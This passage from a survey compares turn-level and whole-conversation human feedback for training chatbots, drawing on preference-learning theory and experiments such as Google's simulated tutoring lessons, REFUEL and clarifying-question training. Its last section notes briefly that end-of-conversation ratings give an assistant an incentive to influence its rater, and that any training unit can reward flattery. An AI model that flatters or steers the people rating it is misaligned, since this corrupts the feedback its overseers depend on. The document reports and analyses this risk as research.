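Finch and colleagues, who designed ABC-Eval, write that dialogue scores may be the most cost-effective and robust way to measure overall quality. They suggest adding ABC-Eval's behaviour labels, or just the few that matter to a project, to find out what a chatbot does well or badly.

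The evidence that dialogue scores are robust is fairly good, since they changed little between most groups of raters. It is less clear whether they make better use of raters' time. A single dialogue score for overall quality takes little time, but with 32 chats per chatbot it separated only one of the six pairs of chatbots. Turn scores for quality separated four and took about 2.5 minutes per chat. The researchers didn't compare the two methods for overall quality using equal amounts of time. Dialogue scores would probably do better in that comparison if the transcripts already existed, because raters could use the time saved to read more chats. If someone had to hold every chat first, at eight minutes each, it would make more sense to get as much information as possible from each one.

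## How much one label tells a learning system

Emory's researchers wanted to measure finished chatbots, but a developer training a chatbot needs labels from which the system can learn which behaviour to change. The choice of unit affects how much of this information a rater can provide per minute. Researchers had already faced this choice when they trained simulated robots from human preferences.

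### Clips, frames and whole attempts

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human choices instead of a given score. People watched two clips of behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds per choice on average. A reward model learned from these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, with a clip's score equal to the sum of the scores of its moments. With 700 choices, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score for each task.

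A longer clip was much more useful than a shorter one, but much less useful per frame. Raters needed a while just to understand the situation in short clips, but for longer clips, rating time grew roughly in line with length. The researchers therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which rating time grew this way.

Below that length, extra footage adds little rating time because the rater spends most of the time getting oriented. Doubling the length of a longer clip about doubles the time needed to judge it but less than doubles the information in the label. Information per minute should therefore be highest near that length. This is perhaps the first clear case of researchers choosing the unit of judgment on those grounds.

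Christiano and colleagues also tried single frames on the robot tasks, using a program as the rater. The program always chose the option with the higher true score, so it made no rating errors, but the robots still learned much less than they did from the same number of comparisons between short clips. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time. The tasks were different, so this doesn't show which unit produced more learning per minute of human time.

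In a conversation, getting oriented mostly means reading the context, which a participant in a live chat has already done.

### What one verdict reveals about each turn

An idealized model can illustrate how much information is lost when a rater gives one verdict on a whole conversation, though it is not an experimental result.

Suppose a rater compares two conversations, A and B, that each have H assistant turns. Let dₜ be how much better A's reply is than B's at turn t. The differences are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the same spread s at every turn. The rater adds them up without error and prefers A if the total D is positive. How often does the rater prefer the conversation with the better reply at a given turn?

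The total contains that turn's difference and H − 1 unrelated ones. Its spread is s√H, because independent variations partly cancel. The correlation between one turn's difference and the total is therefore

ρ = s² / (s × s√H) = 1/√H

The next step is to turn this correlation into a probability that the two numbers have the same sign. Picture an arrow pointing in a random direction on a flat page, and two lines through its base that meet at an angle θ, where cos θ = ρ. The arrow's positions along the two lines behave like the two correlated numbers. They have opposite signs only when the arrow falls in one of two wedges, each θ wide, out of a full circle of 2π. The probability of opposite signs is thus θ/π, and the probability of agreement is

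P = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(1/√H)/π

The last step measures the information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. A label that is right with probability p provides

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is 1 when p is 1 and 0 when p is 0.5.

| Assistant turns | Verdict agrees with the better reply at a given turn | Bits about that turn | Labels needed to establish which reply is better |
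|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.19 | 15 |
| 6 | 63% | 0.05 | 54 |
| 20 | 57% | 0.015 | 186 |

The figures in the last column apply when the same choice between two kinds of reply comes up in many pairs of conversations. They use the same 5% significance test as the estimates for Facebook's chatbots. The number of labels grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns.

A verdict on six turns still carries one bit in total, but only about 0.3 bits concern individual turns (0.05 bits for each of the six). The rest concerns combinations of turns, such as A's good replies outweighing its bad ones, and a learning system can use this information only together with many other verdicts. A participant who chooses between two replies at each of six turns reads about as much assistant text and can provide up to six bits.

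Raters make mistakes, which narrows the gap. If the random error in each judgment is as large as the typical difference at one turn, it has the same effect as adding one more turn to the total. The accuracy of a single-turn comparison then falls from 100% to 75%, while a six-turn verdict's agreement with each turn falls only from 63% to 62%. The turn label now carries about four times as much information about its turn as the six-turn verdict does, instead of 19 times as much. The true ratio is probably somewhat higher, because raters are likely to make larger errors when they have to remember a whole conversation.

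The result also depends on the assumption that every turn matters equally. If the difference at one turn is typically three times as large as at each of the other five, the verdict goes to the dialogue with the better reply at that turn about 80% of the time. An assistant can therefore learn quite well from dialogue-level comparisons to avoid a disastrous reply, such as the almond cake, but it learns little from them about small improvements at other turns.

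A rater can recover some of the lost information by marking the moments that mattered. *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) added such marks to comparisons of robot behaviour, and the robots learned faster. The raters were simulated, so the experiment shows that accurate marks are useful but doesn't test whether people can provide them.

### Yes-or-no labels on long conversations

The loss can be much worse when the rater gives a thumbs up or down to one long conversation instead of comparing two. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that receives one label for each of m equal segments of an attempt. The label is either a noisy measurement of the segment's total reward or a yes/no answer, where the probability of a yes is the sigmoid of that total.

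They measured regret, the reward that the learner misses while it is still finding the best behaviour. With yes-or-no labels, their upper bound on regret contains the factor

exp(H × r / 2m)

where H is the number of steps and r is the largest possible reward for one step. If H is 6 and r is 1, the factor is about 20 for a single label on the whole attempt and 1.6 for a label on every step. Another part of the bound grows with the square root of m, so the overall improvement is from about 20 to 4. These are worst-case limits, not forecasts, but Du and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential penalty of nearly this size.

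A label on a whole dialogue can carry little information about any one reply because the sigmoid curve is nearly flat at high total scores. If an assistant gives six good replies worth one point each, the probability of a thumbs up is 99.8%. Replacing one with a reply worth nothing lowers it only to 99.3%, so the rater will almost certainly give the same label. If the rater judges only that reply, the same change lowers the probability from 73% to 50%.

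With numerical totals, the number of segments makes almost no difference to regret. The learner can try different combinations of actions and work out the value of each from the totals, as a shopper could work out the price of each item from several receipts. A score from 1 to 5 on a whole conversation probably falls between a numerical total and a yes-or-no label, since it carries more detail than a yes or no but can still reach its maximum. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in problems with far more possible situations. In its analysis, dividing attempts at specially chosen points did no better than dividing them into equal lengths.

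Comparing two similar conversations partly avoids the flat region, because their totals nearly cancel and the difference stays close to zero. This helps less when one conversation is far better, because a small change would not change the winner.

A related problem is that all-or-nothing rewards become rarer as a task gains more parts. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model had to solve several separate puzzles and earned a reward only if it solved them all. A model with an 80% chance of solving each puzzle will solve them all 26% of the time if there are six, but only about 1% of the time if there are 20. The paper reports that the advantage of giving credit at each turn grew with the number of puzzles, and that turn-level credit also did better than a single score that allowed partial credit.

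### When more turn labels do not help

A rater often cannot see a reply's full worth when it appears. In the dinner example, Assistant A's question about the budget looks worse than Assistant B's immediate menu, but it leads to a more suitable dinner. Turn labels have had the advantage so far because the model is based on the assumption that raters can see a reply's full worth immediately.

Suppose the question is the better opening. Suppose also that 30% of raters choose it when they compare only the two first replies, and that 60% choose the conversation that began with it when they compare finished conversations. The table shows how often the majority would correctly favour the question, calculated from these two invented percentages.

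| Number of raters | First replies compared | Whole conversations compared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 11 | 8% | 75% |
| 101 | Less than 0.1% | 98% |

Adding raters makes the turn-level majority more certain of the wrong answer. Statisticians call this kind of systematic error bias, and call random scatter between labels variance. When a developer averages n independent scores, the expected squared error is

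bias² + variance / n

Dialogue-level labels have high variance as a measure of any one turn, but collecting more labels can reduce it. Turn-level labels have lower variance but can be biased whenever a reply's worth depends on what follows, and more labels would not reduce that bias.

The turn label works better for the almond cake. A rater who remembers the allergy can see the mistake immediately, so the label has little bias. The best unit can therefore differ between behaviours in the same conversation.

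Dialogue-level labels can be biased too. If raters give too much weight to the last reply, collecting more labels will make the results more precise but won't remove that bias. Developers can also reduce the bias in turn labels, for example by telling raters to consider how useful a question will be later, as Anthropic did, or by having them score the replies after the conversation ends.

### A theorem comparing outcome and step labels

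In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue that labels on whole outcomes are not fundamentally much less informative than labels on each step. Their method starts with attempts labeled only with a total reward. It uses half to find step rewards whose sums match the totals, then fills in the missing step rewards for the other half. A developer can then use any training method designed for step labels.

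Their main theorem limits the error when the learned rewards predict how well a new assistant would do on average:

error ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N)

Here N is the number of labelled attempts, H is the number of steps, |R| is the number of candidate reward models, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage, which is how well the old data represents the new assistant's behaviour. If C is 2, the new assistant reaches each combination of situation and action at every step at most twice as often as the assistant that produced the old data did.

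Surprisingly, coverage of single steps is enough. If a new assistant is twice as likely to take certain actions at each of six steps, whole attempts made up of those actions can be 2⁶ = 64 times as common as before. Over 20 steps, they can be about a million times as common. Earlier analyses often needed coverage of whole attempts, so their guarantees could become useless as attempts got longer.

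Step coverage is enough because different attempts pass through the same situations. A reward model could overrate an early action and underrate a later one so that the errors cancel in the total. But if many attempts pass through the same situation between those two actions, the same early actions will occur with different later ones, and some of the totals will be wrong, which exposes the errors.

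The theorem is less useful for conversations because the situation an assistant faces normally includes everything in the context, and two long conversations almost never have identical contexts. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when the situation contains the whole history, step coverage is essentially the same as coverage of whole attempts. A system could still benefit if it recognized that two contexts were alike in every way that mattered, such as when two users want a nut-free menu on the same budget, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

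The theorem also leaves out much of what makes annotation difficult. It assumes that the total is exactly the sum of the true step rewards, that one of the candidate reward models is correct, and that the labels contain no rater error. The step labels used for comparison are also true rewards, so the theorem doesn't cover human turn scores that ignore later consequences. It applies only to data collected in advance and doesn't account for the cost of each label.

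The number of attempts needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows with H³, so going from six steps to 20 multiplies it by about 37, even if coverage stays the same. This is an upper limit, and the real increase may be smaller. Theorists may ignore such factors, but a developer paying for labels can't, so "not much less informative" doesn't mean equally cheap. The illustration with bits is compatible with the theorem because the number of verdicts there also grew steadily with length, not exponentially.

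For pairwise comparisons, Jia and colleagues prove a similar result with an extra factor of V × e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total score. Doubling V from 1 to 2 raises this factor from about 7 to 109. They regard the exponential part as a basic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. This part reflects the same flat section of the curve that makes a thumbs up on a long conversation uninformative.

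### Where the equivalence fails

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to a learner that collects new data as it learns. When a small amount of well-chosen data could cover everything the learner might do, a learner given outcome labels again needed only moderately more attempts than one given step labels.

But they also constructed a two-step problem in which outcome labels require far more attempts than step labels. The rewards depend on d unknown numbers, and the required number of attempts grows roughly with d² for step labels but exponentially with d for outcome labels. Outcome labels may therefore not be enough even for a short conversation, although nobody has shown that real conversations resemble this problem.

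Chen and colleagues also show that a learner that first fits a reward model to outcomes and then uses it to explore can get stuck collecting uninformative data, and in the worst case no amount of data is enough. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating rewards and future prospects together. RLHF also fits the reward model first, but developers can collect fresh comparisons from varied assistants, so the worst case may be rare in practice.

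Recent experiments still find an advantage for step labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes a method that learns scores for individual reasoning steps from labels on the final outcome. It learns to assign most of the blame for a failure to the weakest step rather than spreading it evenly, which would be the right approach for the almond cake. The method outperformed others that use only outcome labels, but did worse than models trained on human labels for each step. Jia and colleagues would attribute such a gap to imperfect algorithms, and they may be right, but developers still have to choose labels that suit the algorithms currently available.

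### Scoring a reply by how it changes the prospects

The bias in turn labels would disappear if raters could score a reply by its effect on the rest of the conversation. Jia and colleagues prove that one such measure, called the advantage, leads to the same best behaviour as the true rewards:

advantage = expected result after this reply − expected result before it

Suppose conversations with the dinner user end with an average rating of 3.5. If those that continue from the budget question average 4.2, the question has an advantage of 0.7. If those that continue from the immediate menu average 3.4, the menu has an advantage of −0.1.

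Training only on the expected result, known as a Q-value, can lead to poor behaviour. Each turn's Q-value includes all the reward still to come, so a training method that adds up the Q-values of six turns counts a reward earned at the sixth turn six times and one earned at the first turn once. Jia and colleagues construct an example, with total rewards between 0 and 1, in which training on Q-values leads to behaviour that earns at least a third of a point less than the best behaviour.

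The wording of a turn-level question could matter for the same reason. An answer to "How well is this conversation going?" is close to a Q-value, while an answer to "Did this reply improve the chance of a good result?" is closer to an advantage. Raters would still have to guess how the conversation will continue. Developers can instead continue it many times from each reply and compare the results, but the quality of these estimates depends on the real or simulated users who take part.

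### When turn scores cannot be added

Some outcomes are not the sum of separate scores for each step. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) studies rewards that depend on what happened earlier. In one task, a simulated agent must collect a key before it reaches a treasure. Suppose the agent earns one point for doing both in that order, and nothing for the key alone or the treasure without the key. If each event had a fixed score, both scores would have to be zero, so they could not add up to the one point for doing both.

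An assistant might ask about the budget and then use the answer to write a menu. A rater who has read the context could give the question no points and the menu a full point, and the total would be correct. But a method that trains each reply only on its own score would give the assistant no reason to ask.

Early and colleagues add a hidden state, which is a running memory of whatever matters from earlier steps:

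total = Σ R(situationₜ, actionₜ, memoryₜ₊₁)

The learning system has to work out both the rewards and what to remember from only the total for each attempt. In experiments, models with a memory reconstructed the rewards accurately, and agents trained with these models did as well as, or sometimes better than, agents given the true rewards and hidden information. However, a program produced the labels, and the memory needed to hold only two numbers, while a conversation can have many more details that matter later.

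The memory can also represent how the rater forms a judgment. Under the peak-end rule, people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. If one conversation has turn scores of 3, 3, 3 and 5 and another has 4, 4, 4 and 3, the second has the higher average (3.75 against 3.5), but a rater who follows this rule would probably prefer the first. A reward model with a memory could learn to predict that preference, but the labels alone wouldn't show whether the strong finish made the conversation more useful or only made the rater remember it more favorably.

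## Training on turn preferences or conversation preferences: Google's tutoring experiment

The theorems about outcome and step labels leave open which kind of preference produces the better assistant in practice. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google with simulated school lessons, training some teacher models on preferences between single replies and others on preferences between finished lessons. Lang and colleagues, members of the same team, fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to whole conversations in this work.

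### The simulated teacher and student

The researchers had Gemini Ultra, a large Google language model, write whole lessons on topics such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution. In each lesson, the student had a preferred way of learning, such as class discussion or hands-on activities, and a typical reaction to other methods, such as getting anxious or rude. The teacher also had a favourite method, but didn't know the student's. The researchers then trained two much smaller models on these lessons, one to play the teacher and one to play the student, and applied preference training only to the teacher model.

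Gemini Ultra also replaced human raters. For a conversation preference, it read two finished lessons and chose the better one. It was told that in a good lesson, the teacher presents information clearly and enthusiastically and encourages participation, and the student feels comfortable asking questions and challenging ideas.

The researchers produced turn preferences in two ways, both starting from two possible replies to the same context.

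| Training labels | What Gemini Ultra read | What it chose |
|---|---|---|
| Turn preference, predicted effect | The lesson so far and the two replies | The reply that would lead to a better lesson |
| Turn preference, continued conversation | Two finished lessons, one continued from each reply | The better lesson, which decided the better reply |
| Conversation preference | Two finished lessons that shared only their starting point | The better lesson |

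Shani and colleagues argue for comparing whole conversations because a reply's value can depend on what follows, as with a clarifying question or a seller's high opening price. But both turn-level versions also took the rest of the conversation into account. In one, the rater had to predict it, as Anthropic had asked its workers to do, and in the other, the rater could see it.

### How a verdict on a lesson becomes a value for each reply

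To assign credit within a lesson, Shani and colleagues give each reply a value based on how lessons tend to turn out after it. Leaving out a penalty that keeps the teacher close to its original behaviour, the value is

Q(x, y) = E[P(L preferred to L′) | x, y]

x is the lesson so far, and y is the teacher's next reply. L is a complete lesson that continues from y, and L′ is a complete lesson that the current teacher gives from the same starting point. P is the probability that the rater prefers L to L′, and E is the average over the ways both lessons could go.

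A teacher matched against itself wins half the time, so the average value at the start is 0.5. Suppose the student has become anxious, and lessons that continue from this point beat new lessons only 30% of the time. If the teacher offers a class discussion, the figure rises to 45%. The offer has an advantage of 0.15 (0.45 − 0.30), so training makes the offer more likely, even though this lesson will probably still lose. The reply that made the student anxious has a negative advantage because it lowered the chance of winning.

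The system can't run thousands of lessons from every point to measure these averages, so the current teacher gives two lessons on a topic, and a model trained on Gemini Ultra's labels estimates which is better. Another model, the value network, learns to predict the result from an unfinished lesson. Training then favours replies that led to better results than the value network predicted.

One verdict is weak evidence about any single reply, so this method needs many lessons. The researchers trained for 50,000 steps, but a smaller model judged the pairs, so they didn't need a new label from Gemini Ultra for each one. A project with human raters could also use a smaller model as the judge, though it would still need a simulated user to hold that many conversations.

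### How MTPO differs from training on a reward model

Shani and colleagues extended ordinary RLHF to conversations by having the reward model score the finished lesson. Their own method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), uses a preference model that takes two lessons as input and estimates the probability that the first is better, rather than scoring each lesson separately. Both lessons come from the current teacher, so each lesson is compared with stronger alternatives as the teacher improves.

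A preference model can represent choices that no set of scores can reproduce. Suppose a rater prefers a lively lesson to a thorough one, the thorough one to a short one, and the short one to the lively one. The scores would have to satisfy

r(lively) > r(thorough) > r(short) > r(lively)

which is impossible. With such preferences, no lesson is best in every comparison. MTPO instead looks for a teacher that no other teacher beats more than half the time, called a Nash equilibrium. The researchers prove that an idealized version gets steadily closer to this goal, but the version they tested leaves out one of the terms that the proof relies on.

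A variant, MTPO-τ, uses a blend of the current teacher and the original one to produce the lessons it compares. The researchers suspect this helps because a well-trained teacher may give two nearly identical lessons, and it learns little from comparing them.

MTPO may also have an advantage when scores fit the preferences perfectly. In a second simulation, a model played a car dealer trying to sell at a high price, and the researchers generated preferences from the sale prices with the Bradley–Terry formula. MTPO reached an average price score of 58.6, compared with 53.2 for training on a reward model. Circular preferences can't explain this gap, because the formula doesn't produce them. The researchers suggest that the preference model generalized better to conversations unlike those in its training data. This simulation had no turn-level version, so it doesn't help compare turn preferences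 with conversation preferences.

### The results

When Gemini Ultra was the judge, training on conversation preferences gave better results than training on turn preferences for both sizes of teacher. The turn-trained model in this comparison used predicted effects and ordinary RLHF.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF on conversations beats RLHF on turns | 55% | 82% |
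| MTPO-τ beats RLHF on turns | 72% | 95% |
| MTPO-τ beats RLHF on conversations | 71% | 86% |

The 95% may be slightly too high, because the paper also gives the turn-trained model's win rate in the same comparison as 7%, which would leave 93% for MTPO-τ.

Only the first row compares the units under ordinary RLHF. The second row also changes the method, so its larger margins don't measure the benefit of conversation labels alone.

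The 55% result for the smaller teacher is weak evidence because training the same model again from a different random start changes the result. In a separate set of tests with a smaller judge, the win rate for this comparison had a standard deviation of 6 points across pairs of training runs. Chance in the choice of lessons would rarely produce a five-point lead, since each comparison used 1,000 lessons.

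The 82% result is much too large to dismiss in the same way. Part of the increase seems to come from turn training working less well on the larger model. The smaller turn-trained teacher beat its starting model 79% of the time, but the larger one only 71%. With conversation training, the win rate rose from 84% for the smaller model to 90% for the larger. With only two model sizes, it is hard to tell whether the gap would keep growing or whether turn training happened to go badly on one model.

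### The comparison with continued conversations

The continued-conversation version is a stronger test of the unit because its labels also came from finished lessons. To test this version, the researchers used Flan-T5 XL as the judge, a smaller model whose judgments they had found to correlate with Gemini Ultra's. They trained each method three times and used 1,600 lessons per comparison. The table shows how often each conversation-trained teacher beat a teacher trained with RLHF on turn preferences.

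| Trained on conversation preferences | Against predicted effect | Against continued conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 60% | 59% |
| MTPO | 61% | 60% |
| MTPO-τ | 65% | 63% |

Shani and colleagues also trained turn-level teachers with Nash-MD, the single-turn method that MTPO-τ extends. MTPO-τ beat the teachers that learned from predicted effects 76% of the time and those that learned from continued conversations 73% of the time. Conversation-level training therefore produced better teachers than turn-level training under both kinds of algorithm, and its advantage was larger when the algorithm learned directly from preferences.

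The two turn-level versions nearly tied under RLHF, with 51.5% for predicted effect. If the main weakness of turn labels is that raters can't foresee what a reply will lead to, labels based on the actual continuation should have produced a clearly better teacher.

Gemini Ultra may have been unusually good at predicting the student's reactions, since the student had learned from lessons that Gemini Ultra wrote. Human raters might predict them less well. The continuations may also have added enough noise to offset the bias they removed, because a good reply can lead to a bad lesson by chance.

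In either case, conversation training probably got much of its advantage from how the algorithm used the labels. Labels from continued conversations reflect how the original teacher would carry on from each reply, so they become outdated as the teacher changes. Conversation training keeps estimating values from new lessons. It also compares lessons that went in different directions from the start, while a turn preference compares only two branches of the same lesson. The researchers offer both explanations, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

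### Was the comparison fair?

The judge used the same question that had produced the conversation labels. That gave the conversation-trained teachers an advantage over those trained on predicted effects, because the predicted effects came from a differently worded question. The continued-conversation version used the original question, which removes most of this advantage, and it still lost 59% to 41%. The researchers didn't report that comparison with Gemini Ultra as the judge, so it isn't known whether the 82% result for the larger model would hold there.

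Using the same criterion for training and testing is reasonable if that criterion is what the developer wants. Here the question was about the style of the lesson, not its accuracy or how much the student had learned. One sample lesson lists "Ottoman Russia" among the Central Powers in the First World War, a mistake that a judge following the question could easily ignore.

No person gave a preference at any stage. Shani and colleagues note that the goal was to match Gemini Ultra's preferences, so human ratings would have measured success only indirectly. The test is coherent on those terms, but it leaves out the costs and mistakes of human annotation. Unlike a language model, people get tired when reading two long lessons, so their conversation labels could be noisier than the model's.

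The paper doesn't report how many labels each version received, so readers can't check whether the budgets were equal. Human raters would also need different amounts of time to produce the same number of each kind of label. Suppose each lesson has ten teacher replies and a turn preference can concern any of them.

| Label | Average number of teacher replies to read |
|---|---|
| Turn preference, predicted effect | 6.5 |
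| Turn preference, continued conversation | 15.5 |
| Conversation preference | 20 |

For the first row, the rater reads the two candidate replies and an average of 4.5 earlier ones. A rater who chooses at every turn of a live chat would produce ten labels after reading 20 replies. For the same reading time, a project could collect about three times as many separate predicted-effect labels as conversation labels, or ten times as many in live chats. The experiment can't show whether conversation labels would still work better with reading time held equal.

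The simulation also suited conversation training. The teacher had to discover a hidden preference, and an early choice of teaching method could affect the student's mood for the rest of the lesson. When users ask unrelated factual questions, earlier replies matter much less, so the advantage of conversation training would probably shrink. Later researchers have reused the materials. For example, *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) describes experiments with the same lessons, simulated student and reward model, so any peculiarities of the simulation may affect those results too.

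### Two endings from the same context

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, developed a design between the two units, called REFUEL. The assistant chats with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. It then writes two different replies, and each conversation continues separately to the end. A reward model scores both finished conversations. If S continues from reply y, and S′ from reply y′, then on average

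r(S) − r(S′) = Q(x, y) − Q(x, y′)

where Q is now the expected final score. The two conversations are identical before the fork, and the same assistant and user continue both. The replies at the fork are therefore the only systematic reason for a difference in the final scores.

REFUEL is similar to Google's continued-conversation labels, but it collects new pairs as the assistant changes. It also uses the size of the difference rather than only the winner. Training aims for

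new odds of y over y′ = old odds × e^(η × (r(S) − r(S′)))

where η controls how fast the assistant changes. Suppose the conversation that follows the question about the dinner budget scores 4.2, and the one that follows the immediate menu scores 3.4. If η is 1, training tries to make the question about 2.2 times as likely as before, relative to the menu (e^0.8). Unlike MTPO, this method doesn't need a value network.

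Gao and colleagues tested REFUEL on Llama-3-8B, while Llama-3.1-70B played the user. They also trained versions with the same basic update rule that learned only from final replies, or that started from existing conversations instead of the assistant's own. GPT-4 compared each version's replies with the original model's at five turns. The table shows the average win rates.

| Source of the earlier turns | Trained only on the last reply | Trained on replies at any turn, judged by the ending |
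|---|---|---|
| Existing conversations | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| The assistant's own conversations | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

Each change raised the average by two to three points, and the gains roughly added up. With 500 test conversations, each gain isn't much larger than the likely chance error. REFUEL's gain came late in the conversation. On the fifth reply it won 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the table's top-left version, but on the first reply it won 55%, compared with 60%.

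In a test on UltraInteract with user messages written in advance, training only on last replies in the assistant's own conversations gave a win rate of 73%, and REFUEL reached 80%. Training on existing conversations, with replies judged by how the conversation ended, gave only 34%, which was worse than no training. Long-term rewards can therefore make an assistant worse when it learns from conversations it wouldn't have produced itself. This supports the idea that outdated contexts and values, as well as the unit of the label, held back Google's turn-trained teachers.

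REFUEL doesn't directly compare turn labels with conversation labels, because an existing reward model provided all the scores. That model also has to judge whole conversations well, and Li and colleagues used their synthetic pairs to try to correct reward models' weakness at this.

Human raters could judge REFUEL's pairs too. Each label would take more reading than a choice between two replies, but the rater would see each reply's consequences without comparing two unrelated conversations. REFUEL forks each conversation only once. Forking at every turn would be impractical because each fork doubles the number of conversations to finish. *MICA* (2026), on training for emotional support, rejects repeated forking for this reason and combines immediate and long-term rewards instead.

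### The search for a test with human labels

Later experiments have compared the units on other tasks, but mostly without human labels. In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained agents for simulated negotiations and other social situations using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When a conversation went badly, GPT-4o identified the turn where it went wrong. The agent then tried five new continuations from just before that turn, and GPT-4o selected the part of the best one that had made it better than the original.

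The agents' average score, which combined progress towards their goal with the quality of the relationship, was 5.16 before preference training. Training on pairs of single turns raised it to 5.34, pairs of whole conversations to about 5.44, and the selected segments to 5.63. The order was the same with a second base model. Ma and colleagues suggest that whole conversations did worse than segments because training on them penalizes good turns in the losing conversation, and because the winner may have won only through the other speaker being more cooperative. Starting both versions just before the mistake reduces both problems. But the difference between turns and whole conversations was small, and GPT-4o made the judgments in both training and testing.

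Horst, Mazzacara and colleagues (2025), in *Playpen*, found a slight advantage for turns when they trained models to play word games. On new rounds of familiar games, the smaller model scored 33.3 with turn pairs and 32.3 with dialogue pairs, and a larger model also did better with turn pairs. The experiment is weak evidence for either unit, because it used 87,626 turn pairs but only 10,123 dialogue pairs. The researchers also took all the labels from the results of the games and assumed that every turn in a successful game was good. Both kinds of preference training did worse on these games than imitating successful players, which scored 40.1 with the smaller model.

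*DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also used human ratings, but for only part of the process. Three professional annotators held 50-turn conversations with each of five role-playing models and rated the models on four qualities. An AI judge that read whole conversations put pairs of models in the same order as the annotators 67% to 83% of the time, depending on the quality. A version that scored turns separately did so 20% to 63% of the time. The annotators had rated the models after long conversations, so this mainly shows that an automatic judge should use the same unit as the opinion it is meant to predict. The preferences for training came from the AI judge, which compared ten-turn segments that continued the same conversation.

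*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) describes training that did start from human conversation ratings. After video calls averaging about half an hour, people rated how positive they had felt. A language model divided each rating among the other speaker's remarks, and the researchers used the results to train Llama 2. Crowd workers then chose which of several models they would want to talk to again. They picked the newly trained model 20% of the time, compared with 16% for the original Llama 2 and 2% for a version that used a statistical method to divide the same ratings.

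The difference between 20% and 2% suggests that the method of credit assignment can matter as much as the labels. But the language model could also assess each remark without the human ratings, so some of the improvement may have come from its own assessments. Giving it shuffled ratings would have helped test this, but the researchers didn't do so. They also didn't train a version on human turn labels.

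None of these experiments trains one assistant on human turn preferences and another on human conversation preferences under equal conditions. *InterMT*, which has human preferences at both levels, could be a starting point. A fair test would need the same base model and the same amount of paid rater time for each kind of label. It would also need to try each set of labels with both a turn-by-turn algorithm and one that accounts for later consequences, since Google's experiment changed the labels and the algorithm together. People who had not supplied the training labels could then chat with the assistants and judge both the individual replies and the final result of each conversation.

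## Which behaviours each unit rewards: clarifying questions, flattery and steering the user

Experiments comparing training units mostly report which assistant does better overall, but a developer may care more about what the assistant has learned to do. Raters who see only the next reply tend to undervalue a clarifying question, because its benefit comes later. Training on a rating given at the end of the dialogue can reward the question, but it also gives the assistant an incentive to influence the person giving the rating. Training on any unit can reward flattery.

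### Why clarifying questions get low ratings

Suppose 60% of the people who ask an assistant about the rules of football mean soccer, and the other 40% mean American football. The assistant can explain soccer immediately or ask which game the user means. If it explains either game correctly 90% of the time, then

success when answering immediately = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

success when asking first = 0.9

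Asking a clarifying question is better unless avoiding the extra exchange is worth more to users than 0.36 of a correct answer. But a rater who compares only the two replies sees the delay and can't tell whether the assistant will make good use of the user's answer.

Showing raters what happens next solves only part of the problem. Raters who meant soccer will still prefer the immediate explanation, because it gives them the same information sooner. They are the majority, so guessing wins the vote even though asking would serve more people. Developers also need to count how many users got what they wanted from each reply, which can produce a different winner from the vote.

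In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) took short factual questions for which human annotators had recorded the possible answers, and simulated one user for each answer. When the assistant asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied and the assistant then answered. The clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. The researchers scored immediate answers the same way and preferred them when scores tied, to discourage needless questions.

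Three small language models were first trained to ask clarifying questions, then trained further with DPO on pairs of candidate questions. Each version of the DPO training used the same candidates but labelled them differently. In one version, an existing reward model trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn preferences ranked the questions without access to what followed. In another, the ranking depended on the answers that users eventually received.

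The test had 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous, with 3.7 possible answers on average. GPT-4 played the users. The table shows how well the assistants' answers matched the expected ones, as F1 scores out of 100.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks first, trained only on examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks first, questions ranked by the reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
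| Asks first, questions ranked by eventual answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking by eventual answers scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than ranking by the reward model. This supports the argument, but the reward model was trained on general conversations, while the other labels came from the same kind of factual question as the test. A reward model trained on single-turn judgments of these questions might have done better.

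Asking for clarification also helped on questions with only one correct answer, where Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find correct answers in general. A less encouraging explanation is that the simulated users, unlike most real users, already knew the answer. The researchers counted a reply as a failure if it contained the answer itself, but it could still contain a useful hint.

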